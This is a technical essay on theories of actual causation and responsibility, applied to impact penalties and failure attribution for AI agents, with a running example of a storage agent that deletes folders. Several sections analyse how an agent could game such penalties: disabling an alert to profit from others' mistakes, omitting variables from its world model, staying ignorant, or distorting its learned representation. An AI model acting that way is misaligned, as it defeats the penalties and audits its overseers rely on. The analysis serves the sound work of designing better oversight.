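Comparing routes creates a problem with switches, which are events that only select how an inevitable outcome arrives. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, use a light that two circuits can power. A switch S turns on one circuit or the other, and the light Y comes on either way:

R₁ = S  
R₂ = not S  
Y = R₁ or R₂

If S = 1, then R₁ = 1, R₂ = 0 and Y = 1. Intuitively, the position of the switch did not cause the light to come on. A storage agent is like the switch if the company has ordered a purge and the agent only chooses which of two servers carries it out.

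CNESS counts the switch as a cause, because S = 1 works through R₁ and S = 0 would have worked through R₂. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition does too, because the light stays off if we hold R₂ at its actual value of 0 and set S to 0. Beckers's *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) extends his approach to models whose equations can allow more than one result, and Lee and Bareinboim prove that this version also counts the switch as a cause. The definition from Beckers and Vennekens excludes the switch, because both of its positions are NESS causes of the light.

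A penalty that counted switches as causes would apply to an agent that carried out an unavoidable purge, whichever server it chose. If the agent could refuse to choose, the penalty would give it a reason to refuse, and the purge would wait for a person.

### Productive actual causation

Lee and Bareinboim's definition is designed to exclude switches and still count preempting causes. X = x is a cause of Y = y if there is an alternative value x′, and a set of witness variables that would not change if we set X to x′, for which three conditions hold:

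1. **Dependence.** Setting X to x′ and the witnesses to some chosen values prevents the outcome, and no smaller group of changes to these variables would.
2. **Production.** On some path from X to Y, every intermediate variable changes under that intervention and is itself a cause of the outcome.
3. **Asymmetry.** In the model where X has the value x′, x′ does not meet the first two conditions for the same outcome.

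Unlike in the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the witnesses may take values they did not actually have, but they must be variables that the candidate cause does not affect.

To test whether the agent's command caused the loss when the clean-up job was due:

1. Setting A to 0 changes both AD and CD, so only C can be a witness. If we set A and C to 0, the folder survives. Setting only A to 0 lets the job remove it, and setting only C to 0 lets the agent remove it, so both changes are needed.
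2. The path runs from A through AD to L. AD changes from 1 to 0. It is also a cause of the loss, by the same test with C = 0 as the witness.
3. Suppose the agent had not sent the command. For *that* to meet the dependence condition, sending the command would have to help save the folder. It never does, so the asymmetry condition holds.

The agent's command is therefore a cause. The job fails the production condition because its only path runs through CD, which stays at 0 when we remove the job. The switch fails the dependence condition. Both circuits change with S, so neither can be a witness, and without a witness the light comes on anyway.

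| Definition | Deletes before the clean-up job | Selects the circuit | Turns off the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Beckers and Vennekens, without timing | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| CNESS | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Lee and Bareinboim | Cause | Not a cause | Cause |

Productive actual causation counts double prevention as causation, so despite its name it does not capture production in Hall's sense. It also counts omissions as causes. In Lee and Bareinboim's example, a gardener's failure to water a plant causes its death. A designer using this definition would still have to compare the agent's action only with inaction, as under the Halpern–Pearl definition.

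The definition covers only single-variable causes, and Lee and Bareinboim leave joint causes to future work. This limit matters less here than under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, because each of two simultaneous deletions counts as a cause by itself. But when a hundred agents overload a server that crashes at sixty, a designer should not have to search for a witness among the other 99 by trial and error. The method is fast only when each variable has few direct inputs and the paths are short. On random models of 20 variables with at most three inputs each, the median check took under a second, while checks under the rival definitions exceeded a ten-second limit beyond about 12 variables.

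Early preemption is a more serious limit. If the clean-up software sees the agent's command and cancels its own job, CD = (C and not A). When the model includes the fact that the job was due as a fixed background condition, this becomes CD = not A, and the equations are the same as those of the switch. The agent's command then doesn't count as a cause of the loss, although the agent removed the folder. Lee and Bareinboim suggest recording in the outcome who brought it about. If L can be "lost to the agent", "lost to the job" or "not lost", its actual value, "lost to the agent", depends on the agent's command.

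Beckers's unused script (S = 1), which the employee never approved (E = 0), causes trouble as well. The equations were

C = not E  
L = (S and E) or C

If we take E as the witness, set it to 1, and also set S to 0, neither the script nor the job runs, and the folder survives. Neither change is enough alone, and S feeds directly into L, so the first two conditions hold. The third also holds, because once S is 0, the only way to save the folder is to stop the job, and changing S back to 1 doesn't help. The unused script is therefore a cause by itself, whereas under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition it was only part of a cause.

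The definition again does not count the obedient agent as a cause. Setting A₁ and A₂ to 0 saves the folder, but so does setting A₁ to 0 alone, which violates the dependence condition. Lee and Bareinboim also leave open whether adding variables to a model always preserves the definition's verdicts, though they prove that one kind of endless alternation between verdicts cannot occur.

### A production penalty and a dependence penalty

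To compare the two relations as penalties, we need a version of Hall's production that works with equations. In a model where 1 stands for an event and 0 for its absence, a rough version requires a NESS chain on which every variable equals 1, so the chain contains no omissions. The production penalty is 1 if such a chain connects the agent's action to the loss, and 0 otherwise. The but-for penalty is again the actual value of L minus the value it would have had without the agent's action.

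When the clean-up job is due, the chain A = 1, AD = 1, L = 1 contains only events, so the production penalty is 1. The but-for penalty at 04:00 is 1 − 1 = 0. In the alert case, the only chain from Q to L passes through B = 0, so the production penalty is 0, while the but-for penalty is 1 − 0 = 1. Suppose that either action earns the agent 0.5:

| Action | Score with the but-for penalty | Score with the production penalty |
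|---|---|---|
| Deletes the folder before the clean-up job | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| Turns off the alert before the employee's purge | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |

Under the production penalty, an agent seeking more space has a reason to remove safeguards and wait for other people's mistakes. The but-for penalty discourages this only to the extent that the agent expects a mistake. If the agent estimates a one-in-ten chance of a mistaken purge, the expected penalty is 0.1, and turning off the alert still scores 0.4.

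The production penalty also stops at some of the remote effects. The company lost the contract because it did *not* deliver the drawings. Let H = 1 if it delivers them:

H = N and not L  
K = N and not H

The client asks for the drawings (N = 1) and the folder is gone (L = 1), so H = 0 and K = 1. The chain from the deletion to the lost contract passes through an omission, so the agent did not produce the loss of the contract, the dismissal or the late traffic jam. Neither the but-for test nor the Halpern–Pearl definition distinguished these effects from the loss of the folder.

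But this line can wrongly exclude some harms. If an agent deletes a hospital's allergy records and a doctor then prescribes a drug that kills a patient, the death also follows from an omission, because the doctor never saw the allergy warning. Few people would want to leave that death out of the penalty.

The line can also disappear when the model is less detailed. With the original equation K = min(L, N), every variable on the chain equals 1, so the agent produces the loss of the contract. Hall noticed the same difficulty in a device that fires only when it receives two signals. Both signals seem from outside to produce the firing, but one of them may work only by stopping something inside the device that would have blocked the other. He concludes that judgements of production are relative to a level of description.

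### Combining the two

Hall argues that dependence is what matters to rational decisions. Suppose you care only about whether your team wins, and it will certainly win if you stay on the bench but will probably lose if you play. You should stay on the bench, even though you could help produce a win only by playing. Production matters to a decision only if you care who or what produces the outcome. A designer who cares only about whether the folders survive should therefore base the penalty on dependence. A designer who also wants the agent not to delete other people's folders *itself*, even ones that would be deleted anyway, has a reason to penalize production.

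One way to combine them is to penalize only effects that the agent produced and that also depended on it. This excludes the traffic jam, but gives a penalty of 0 in both rows of the table, so the agent can exploit both gaps. Penalizing an effect that meets *either* condition gives a penalty of 1 in both rows, but includes the traffic jam again.

Separate weights are more flexible. With a weight of 1 on dependence and 0.2 on production, an ordinary deletion scores 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, and turning off the alert before a certain purge scores −0.5. Deleting a folder that the job was about to remove scores 0.3, which may be what the company wants. The designer would have to measure dependence against the inaction baseline. Otherwise, an agent could schedule the job itself and get the same reduced penalty.

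Even a penalty on either relation misses some cases. Hall imagines a second escort who would have shot down the enemy pilot if Billy had not. The bombing no longer depends on Billy's shot, and the shot still does not produce it, yet people are inclined to give Billy some credit. In the storage system, suppose that a maintenance script is due to turn off the alert at 02:15 (J = 1) unless the agent has already done so, and let V = 1 if the script turns it off:

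V = J and not Q  
B = P and not (Q or V)  
L = P and not B

With J, P and Q all equal to 1, the folder is lost. Setting Q to 0 makes V equal 1, which keeps the alert off and L at 1, so the but-for penalty is 0. The production penalty is also 0, because the chain again passes through B = 0.

The modified Halpern–Pearl definition does count the agent's action here. If we hold V at its actual value of 0 and set Q to 0, the alert blocks the purge and the folder survives. CNESS counts it too, because the script would have worked through V, whereas the agent's action did not. With either definition, a designer can close this gap and the two in the table with a single rule. But the designer must then accept penalties for switches, and can no longer set a lower penalty for deleting a folder that was about to disappear.

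## How the choice of variables changes the verdict

Every verdict on the agent so far has depended on a model that contained the right variables. An agent's own world model may not contain them, and leaving out just one can change the verdict on what the agent caused.

### Two models of one deletion

On the night with the clean-up job, the agent sends its command (A = 1), the job is due (C = 1), and the detailed model is

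AD = A  
CD = C and not AD  
L = AD or CD

Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the agent's command is a cause of the loss, because the folder survives if we set A to 0 while holding CD at 0. The job is neither a cause nor part of one.

Now remove AD and CD by substituting their equations into the last line:

L = A or (C and not A) = A or C

If we set A to 0, L stays at 1, because C is still 1 and we no longer have CD to hold fixed. So the agent's command is not a cause by itself, and by symmetry neither is the job. Setting both to 0 saves the folder, so the two together are the cause. The agent's command, previously a cause by itself, is now only part of one, and so is the job, even though it never touched the folder. The equation is now the same as in the case where two agents send the command at the same moment, although the events of the night have not changed.

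Removing the variables one at a time locates the problem:

| Variables in the model | Agent's command | Clean-up job |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, AD, CD, L | Cause | Not part of a cause |
| A, C, CD, L | Cause | Not part of a cause |
| A, C, AD, L | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |
| A, C, L | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |

The verdict depends on CD, which records that the job did not remove the folder.

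Suppose again that the deletion earns 0.5 and the penalty for causing a loss is 1. If the penalty covers only complete causes, the agent scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 with either of the first two models and 0.5 with either of the last two. An agent that calculates its own penalty therefore gains 1 point by leaving CD out. If the penalty also covers parts of causes, the agent is penalized in every model, but in the last two so is whoever scheduled the job.

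### What makes a model a good one

In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2010), Halpern and Hitchcock accept that judgements of actual causation are partly subjective, because the world determines which equations are right for a given set of variables, but nothing comparable determines which variables to pick. A traffic engineer might say that the design of the road caused a car crash, while a psychologist might name the driver's recent breakup. Each answer is reasonable given suitable variables. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends this kind of relativity within interventionism, a theory meant to provide causal concepts that help people work out how to manipulate things.

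Subjective choices are still open to criticism, and Halpern and Hitchcock offer several grounds for objecting to a model.

One problem is that the model cannot distinguish between the rival explanations. To argue that one event rather than another caused the outcome, we need a variable whose value depends on which of them caused it. In a shooting, this could be the side on which the bullet entered, and in the storage system it could be a log entry naming the process that removed the folder. Under the modified definition, such a variable is necessary but not sufficient. AD also has a different value when the job deletes the folder, but a model that includes AD without CD still treats the agent and the job alike.

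A variable may also have too few values. One example is the storage system that collects orders overnight and carries out whichever arrived first. If the model allows only "delete" or "no order", its equation has the folder deleted if either order arrives, and doesn't distinguish between the two orders. With "archive" as a third value, the equation can express which order the system carries out when the two differ.

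Different variables should be logically independent of each other. "The agent deleted a file" and "the agent deleted a large file" cannot both be variables, because setting the first to 0 and the second to 1 describes an impossible situation. The values of a single variable should exclude one another and cover every relevant possibility. If one variable is 1 when the agent removes the folder and 0 when the job does, it has no value for the case where neither removes it. The folder is then lost in every case the model allows, so its loss does not depend on any variable.

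A model can also fail when it uses one variable for the same thing at two different times. Suppose the job runs only if the folder is still there, and the folder is lost if the job runs. If J stands for the job running and a single variable L stands for the loss, the equations are J = not L and L = J, which have no solution. Using separate variables for the folder at 02:30 and at 04:00 removes the contradiction.

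A variable can also presuppose that something happened. A variable for whether Jones dies just before his 80th birthday or lives on presupposes that he was born, so his birth cannot be a cause of his death in a model with that variable. Likewise, a variable with the values "lost" and "kept" presupposes that the folder existed, so creating the folder does not by itself expose an agent to a penalty for its loss.

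These criteria bear on switches, which the modified definition counted as causes. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, an engineer sends a train down the left track, and both tracks lead to the station. Variables for "the train takes the left track" and "the train takes the right track" are suspect, because the train cannot be on both at once. Halpern and Hitchcock prefer variables for whether each track is *blocked*. The storage equivalent is an unavoidable purge that the agent assigns to one of two servers. Let S = 1 if it picks the first server, and let F₁ and F₂ be 1 if the first or second server is out of order:

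L = (S and not F₁) or (not S and not F₂)

Both servers work, so F₁ = F₂ = 0. Setting S to 0 leaves L at 1 whichever variables we hold at their actual values. The choice of server is now only part of a cause, along with the second server working, so a penalty on complete causes no longer applies to it. Under the 2005 version, which Halpern and Hitchcock used, the choice still counts as a cause because we can imagine a broken server.

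### Adding more detail

Halpern and Hitchcock also suggested a test of whether a model has enough variables. If the verdict eventually stops changing as we add more, we have a strong reason to accept it, but if it keeps alternating, a lawyer could object to any model in the series. In his 2014 work on stability, Halpern proved that the verdict can alternate forever.

His proof concerns the 2005 version and uses *conservative* extensions, which add variables without altering any of the relations among the old ones. Suppose that a disk fails and a folder is lost while the agent is running an unrelated task (A = 1). In the first model, L = 1 whatever the value of A, so the task did not cause the loss. Now add X, which is 1 if no engineer is on duty, as is usual at that hour. Had an engineer been on duty and the agent idle, the engineer would have noticed the failing disk and copied the folder:

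L = A or X

As before, L is 1 regardless of A as long as X keeps its usual value of 1. But the 2005 version lets us change X by imagining an engineer on duty. The loss then depends on the agent's task, so the task becomes a cause. Halpern then adds a variable Y that normally copies X, and an equation for L under which the loss can fail to occur when X and Y differ. The loss now depends on the task only if we change both X and Y. The 2005 version also requires the loss to occur when we change only one of them, and it doesn't. The task is therefore no longer a cause, and the modeller can repeat these two steps indefinitely.

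Halpern calls the result "somewhat disconcerting" but doubts that it matters in practice. He argues that people would probably have already noticed a variable that made a difference in ordinary circumstances, and that most other variables matter only in very abnormal ones. This argument is reasonable for people trying to understand an accident, but it is less reassuring when an agent's score depends on which variables it notices.

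Considering normality can stop the verdict from alternating as variables are added. Suppose the definition considers only imagined worlds at least as normal as the actual one, and any world in which a new variable departs from its equation counts as less normal. Halpern proves that a single event that is not a cause then remains a non-cause however many variables we add. A group of events can still change from non-cause to cause, but it cannot go from cause to non-cause and back. Halpern admits that the assumption is strong. The normality ranking ignores the circumstances of the case, and showing that Suzy's throw broke the bottle already requires a world in which she and Billy don't do what they actually did. Relying on normality would also bring back the problem of the agent that deletes folders every night until deletion counts as normal.

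Under the modified definition, a single event that is a cause in one model remains a cause in every conservative extension, even without any appeal to normality. The same witness is still available, and holding it fixed has the same result in the larger model. Adding detail therefore never removes a complete cause, but it can create one. In a model with only a switch and a light that comes on either way, the switch is not a cause, but adding the two circuits makes it one. An agent penalized for complete causes therefore has a reason to leave detail out and no reason to invent any. The guarantee does not extend to parts of causes, as the clean-up job shows.

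### A theory that gives one answer

Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, develops a theory that gives the same verdict in every correct model. This requires an account of which models are correct. Gallow allows a modeller to replace an outside variable with its actual value, and to drop an intermediate variable that has one input and at most one output, as long as the input does not also feed directly into that output. After either step, every remaining equation must still be able to yield each value of its variable.

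Applying these rules to the detailed model does not yield L = A or C. Gallow rejects the same equation as incorrect in an equivalent case, because it implies that the two candidate causes act along separate paths, when in fact one cut off the other.

The rules do expose a weakness in the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. Take early preemption, in which the clean-up software sees the agent's command and cancels its own job:

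AD = A  
CD = C and not A  
L = AD or CD

The agent's command is a cause here, with CD as the witness. Gallow's rules let us replace C with 1, so that CD = not A, and then drop CD:

AD = A  
L = AD or not A

Setting A to 0 now leaves L at 1, whether or not we hold AD fixed. The command is not part of a cause either, because AD = 1 is a cause by itself and any group containing both fails the minimality condition. So after two steps that Gallow considers harmless, the agent's command no longer counts as a cause or as part of one.

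On Gallow's own theory, the command is a cause both before and after these steps. The theory divides each variable's values into *default* values, which persist unless something acts on them, and *deviant* ones. Roughly, one event causes another if both are deviant and a path connects them on which each value depends on the one before. A deviant value depends on an earlier deviant value if changing the earlier one would change the later one, with the later one's other direct inputs held fixed. In the last model, L = 1 depends on AD = 1, and AD = 1 depends on A = 1. A further condition covers paths that divide and rejoin.

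This approach requires someone to decide which values are deviant. The equations for the cancelled job are the same as those for a switch, so only the labels can distinguish the two cases. Sending a delete command is a departure from doing nothing, but using one of two servers is not a departure from using the other. Gallow works with simple artificial neurons, for which firing is the deviant state, and leaves a general test to others. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, argues that people with realist sympathies have reason to resist building norms into the metaphysics of causation in this way. The labels also create a practical problem for a designer, because whoever assigns them partly decides the penalty.

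Gallow also concludes that when two agents delete a folder at the same time, they cause the loss jointly and neither causes it individually, which he acknowledges is a minority view. Andreas and Günther raise a similar objection to counterfactual theories in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*. If Suzy and Billy break a window together and only the combination of their throws counts as the cause, Suzy could tell a court that she did not cause the damage. A penalty based on Gallow's theory would have to cover agents whose actions are only part of a joint cause.

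Third, the choice of variables can change whether the agent seems to produce the loss. When the agent turned off the alert before the employee's purge, the equations were B = P and not Q, and L = P and not B. Replacing P with 1 and dropping B leaves L = Q, in which the agent seems to produce the loss directly. Gallow therefore widens the definition of production until the agent counts as a cause in both versions. That closes a gap in the production penalty. But by the same reasoning, the agent also caused the loss of the contract, and the omission that separated the contract from the folder no longer limits the penalty.

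In Gallow's later theory, in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, adding variables to a model never overturns a verdict that one thing caused another. Under such a rule, an agent could not escape a penalty by adding detail, though it might by leaving some out.

Lee and Bareinboim conclude instead that the distinction between preemption and switching depends on the model, because any definition that rejects switches as causes must also reject a preempting cause when the model omits the steps between it and the outcome. In their example, two clients write to one server. Whether one client or both caused the result can depend on whether the model records whose version survived or only that some version did.

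### When the agent learns its own variables

An agent that learns a world model from data must also learn which variables to use. Causal representation learning tries to recover causal variables from raw data such as images or logs, but the modeller still has to make choices because, without interventions or further assumptions, the same data usually fit many different sets of variables.

A penalty computed from a model can cover only what the model represents. If the storage agent's model has no variable for the contract, losing the contract adds nothing to the penalty. Missing links between variables also matter, as Reyd and colleagues showed in tests with incomplete causal graphs.

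Merging variables can hide who caused a loss, or the loss itself. A world model with a single variable for "something removed the folder" does not show who removed it, which is the same defect as in L = A or C. If the model tracks only the number of files, an agent can delete a client's 40 drawings and write 40 temporary files, and the model will show no change. Both results again follow by calculation, but how often learned models merge the variables that matter is an empirical question.

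A more troubling possibility is that training under the penalty changes the representation. Let φ be the learned function that turns a state into a list of numbers, and suppose the penalty is

λ · |φ(s) − φ(b)|

Halving every number that φ produces halves the penalty, even though the agent behaves exactly as before. A φ that gives the same output for every state reduces the penalty to zero. If training can adjust φ to increase the agent's total reward, the formula therefore creates an incentive to shrink the penalty without changing the agent's behavior. So far, the claim that a capable agent would end up with such a representation rests on argument, not experiment.

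Lindner and colleagues describe a similar result with a less suspicious cause. An advanced system might benefit from changing its features to predict consequences better, but the designer would then lose control over how finely those features divide the world. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, assume that the agent does not tamper with its world model to cheat on the penalty. They compare such cheating to reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that determines its reward. A designer can block the most direct way to tamper with the world model by training φ only to predict and never on the penalized reward. But a model trained this way may still ignore a folder that nobody has opened for a year.

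### Taking the choice away from the agent

The oldest remedy is for people to choose the variables. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in 2017 that designers describe the world with an enormous list of features, detailed but much coarser than the positions of atoms. As Naiff and Goel present the idea, there could be billions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The agent estimates each one with and without its own activity. One measure of impact that they give is the expected size of the largest difference:

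D = E[ max over i of |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(b)| ]

Here φᵢ is the i-th feature, and the designer fixes it in advance.

A fixed list of features prevents the agent from choosing features that hide its effects, provided that its estimates are honest. But the formula still has a loophole. Suppose that one feature is the share of the disk in use, another is the share of client folders present, and the task requires freeing 10% of the disk. D is then at least 0.1 whatever else happens, so the agent can delete up to a tenth of the client folders without increasing D. Adding up the differences instead would close this loophole, but would bring back the problem of billions of incidental changes.

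Features that look natural also don't reliably match what people care about. Naiff and Goel recount an argument about measuring impact by the state of large objects such as planets. An AI's actions might slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. Killing every human would be a trivial change by comparison, because it would displace far less mass. Somebody therefore has to choose the features with human concerns in mind, which is part of what impact measures were supposed to avoid.

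The designer could instead give the causal model to a separate auditor, which would calculate the penalty from system logs. The auditor would fill the role of the opposing party in court, which is missing when an agent assesses itself. For the clean-up job, the auditor needs only a reliable record of which process removed the folder. The agent would no longer directly control the variables, but it could still learn which effects the auditor's model omits and choose actions whose harm is among those effects. The model would omit more effects if the auditor understood the system less well than the agent does.

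If several models are used, their verdicts have to be combined. Gallow notes that if one correct model is enough to establish causation, causation is easy to establish and its absence is hard to establish, and that the reverse is true if causation must hold in every correct model. Both rules are risky as the basis for a penalty if almost any model can be included. Under the 2005 definition, Halpern's construction can make an unrelated event a cause of almost anything that happened, so a single model with an imaginary engineer could be enough to count the agent as a cause. Under the modified definition, a rule that requires the agent's action to be a complete cause in every model would clear the agent if one model used L = A or C. The models therefore have to meet criteria like those of Halpern and Hitchcock, and the agent should not choose which models are used.

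Causal abstraction gives conditions under which coarse and fine models agree. A map τ translates each state of the fine model into a state of the coarse one. The coarse model is an exact abstraction if intervening in the fine model and then translating the result always gives the same state as making the corresponding intervention in the coarse model. In the storage example, τ drops AD and CD. For any values of A and C, both models give the same value of L, and the folder survives only if A and C are both 0. L = A or C is therefore an exact abstraction of the detailed model, although the two models give different verdicts on what caused the loss.

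The but-for test gives the same verdict in both models because it requires only an intervention on A. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition also requires us to hold CD fixed, which is impossible in the coarse model. An abstraction that drops variables must keep the event, the outcome and a witness to preserve a verdict that a single event is a cause. The intervention that established the verdict then has the same result in both models. A designer could therefore compress much of the storage model but keep the record of what the clean-up job did. Finding the variables to keep still requires a detailed model, and the designer has to repeat the search for every outcome that the penalty covers.

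## Dividing one effect among several agents

A designer who knows which agents caused a loss must still decide how much to penalize each of them. If the penalty applies to every agent whose action is part of a cause, two agents that delete the same folder each receive the full penalty, and so does each of the hundred agents that together overload the server. A designer who finds this excessive needs a way to grade the agents or to divide the penalty among them.

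### Degree of responsibility and degree of blame

In 2004 Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern defined a *degree of responsibility*, which Halpern later summarised as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. Those other changes must not prevent the outcome by themselves. A but-for cause has degree 1, because k = 0, and an event that is not a cause has degree 0.

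Halpern's example is an election with eleven voters. If Mr. B wins 6–5, any of his six supporters could have reversed the result by switching sides, so each has degree 1. If he wins 11–0, five of his supporters would have to switch, making the vote 6–5, before the result depended on any one of the remaining six. So k = 5, and each voter has degree 1/6. The modified definition also gives 1/6 if we divide 1 by the number of events in a cause, because any six of the eleven votes form a cause.

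Two agents that delete the folder together each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. When a hundred agents overload a server that crashes when sixty agents use it, forty would have to drop out before the crash depended on any one of the rest, so each has degree 1/41.

*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) uses the same measure to explain the output of classifiers and to find faulty parts in circuits. An input has degree 1 if changing it alone changes the classifier's answer, and degree 1/3 if two further changes are needed. Finding the smallest set of further changes is intractable in general, even when every input is yes or no.

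The *degree of blame* is the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed when it acted:

blame = Σᵢ pᵢ · rᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the agent assigned to situation i, and rᵢ is its degree of responsibility in that situation. For each marksman in Halpern's firing squad, the sum of pᵢrᵢ is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1/10.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that nine other agents will delete the folder at the same moment, and a 10% chance that none will. Its degree of blame for deleting the folder is 0.9 × 1/10 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. If the other nine then do nothing, the agent is fully responsible for the loss, but its blame is still 0.19.

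A penalty based on blame would therefore give the agent a reason to stay ignorant. An agent that never checks whether anyone uses the folder can keep assigning a low probability to harm. To avoid this, a designer could calculate blame using the probabilities that a careful agent would have reached.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a total among the participants. Imagine that n agents join one at a time, and let v(S) be the outcome when only the agents in the set S take part. An agent's contribution is the change in v when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over all n! possible orders:

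φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [v(Sᵢ and i) − v(Sᵢ)]

The sum runs over the orders, and Sᵢ is the set of agents that joined before agent i.

For the election, let v(S) = 1 if Mr. B wins when only the supporters in S vote for him and everyone else votes for his opponent. With eleven supporters, the sixth to join always secures the victory. Each supporter is sixth in 1/11 of the possible orders, so each has a value of 1/11. In the 6–5 election, Mr. B needs all six supporters, so the last to join secures the victory, and each has a value of 1/6.

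The contributions in any one order add up to the whole change in v, from 0 to 1, so their averages also add up to 1. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to divide the part of an action's effect that passes through later agents' reactions. Degrees of responsibility have no fixed total, because each measures how close one voter was to deciding the election. They add up to 6 in the 6–5 election and 11/6 in the 11–0 election.

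A Shapley value that uses only outcomes gives the wrong answer for the night with the clean-up job. The folder survives if neither the agent nor the job acts, and it is lost if either or both do. Whichever joins first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so averaging over the two orders gives each 1/2, although the job never touched the folder. Two simultaneous deletions have the same table of outcomes, so any formula that uses only this table must give both cases the same answer. If we instead hold CD at its actual value of 0 when we calculate v, the job by itself no longer removes the folder, and the agent's value is 1.

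Degree of responsibility has a different weakness. Suppose that one agent can delete the folder by itself, two others can delete it only by acting together, and all three send their commands:

L = A₁ or (A₂ and A₃)

Saving the folder requires stopping the first agent and one of the other two. The two causes are A₁ with A₂ and A₁ with A₃, and all three agents have degree 1/2. The first agent's degree is no higher than the others', even though it belongs to both causes. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the first agent and 1/6 for each of the others.

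Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that an agent's degree of responsibility should take into account how many causes the agent belongs to and how far it can manipulate that degree. The models in the title describe several agents acting over many steps under uncertainty, each seeing only part of the situation. In their simulations, the definition of actual cause affected how much responsibility each agent received. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) speeds up the search for causes with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the more promising combinations of changes first. It then assigns each agent a degree of responsibility based on the causes found.

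### Naming a single culprit

Developers of multi-agent AI systems usually look for a single mistake, the agent that made it, and the step at which it occurred. The Who&When benchmark, published in 2025, contains 184 logs of failed runs, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive error. The decisive error is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. This definition is a but-for test with a rule for breaking ties. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that the best early methods, which used a language model to read and judge the log, named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

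Results have improved a good deal. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) named the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 52.7%. It maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards. In one failed run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent overlooked one film in it at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. DeFA correctly chose step 16. Better language models explain part of the progress, since one of the original methods, which repeatedly halves the log, now finds the right step in up to 37.5% of cases. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports finding the right step slightly more often than the methods it was tested against, at much lower cost, but it was not compared with DeFA.

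Scores are higher on *Who&When Pro*, a set of 12,326 failures. Its creators replayed a successful run exactly up to some step and then injected an error, so they knew where each failure began. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 90.86% of these failures with a method that ranks log entries mainly by their wording. The same method found the right step in only 27.06% of a set of failures that had arisen naturally.

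Injected errors can leave clues to their location that have nothing to do with causation. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs from Who&When Pro in which an agent plays a text game. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the injected error, so choosing the last step with reasoning almost always identified the error. Judges trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. Judges without this training lost at most 9 points.

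A single label also cannot describe a joint cause. If two agents make mistakes that are each enough to ruin the run, correcting only one won't save it, so neither mistake is decisive. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts several answers because experts can reasonably blame different steps. But when several agents can be at fault, giving partial credit can reward blaming all of them. On another benchmark, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% with partial credit, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

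### Replay as a causal test

A judge that reads a log has to guess what would have happened without the mistake, so it cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. Engineers can test this with a replay, in which they restore the system to a saved state, change one thing and let it run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should support the claim with a test of this kind, or with a method that such tests have validated.

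The replay may be inaccurate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, and ran a fixed series of actions from each. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not recorded the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. When they restored that position too, the copies matched the original in all 24 cases. The final grade was the same throughout, so comparing only the end results would have missed the problem.

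To test the deletion, engineers should first replay the night with the agent's command in place and check that events unfold as they originally did. A replay without the command shows what the command changed only if the first replay matches.

### Audita

Du and Chen's system, Audita, combines replay with degrees of responsibility. It investigates harm in groups of software agents, robots and human supervisors as follows:

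1. Everyone signs each message they send, cites the earlier messages they acted on, and states the effect the message should have. The system seals the messages in a record that people can add to but cannot alter without detection.
2. After an incident, the operator specifies the harmful outcome, and Audita traces the citations back from it.
3. A production filter discards commands whose stated effect never reached the outcome.
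4. Audita applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to the commands that remain and to any required messages that nobody sent. With |X| events in the cause and |W| variables in the witness, the grade is 1/(|X| + |W|). Each agent receives the highest grade of any cause it belongs to.
5. Audita replays the incident without each proposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a set margin.

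The filter changes the agent's grade in the example with the clean-up job. Without it, the cause is the agent's command and the witness is CD, so the grade would be 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, even though nothing else caused the loss. The filter discards the job because the job never removed the folder. The loss then depends on the agent's command with no witness, and the grade is 1. In the incidents Du and Chen study, a message belongs to some cause exactly when it passes the NESS test.

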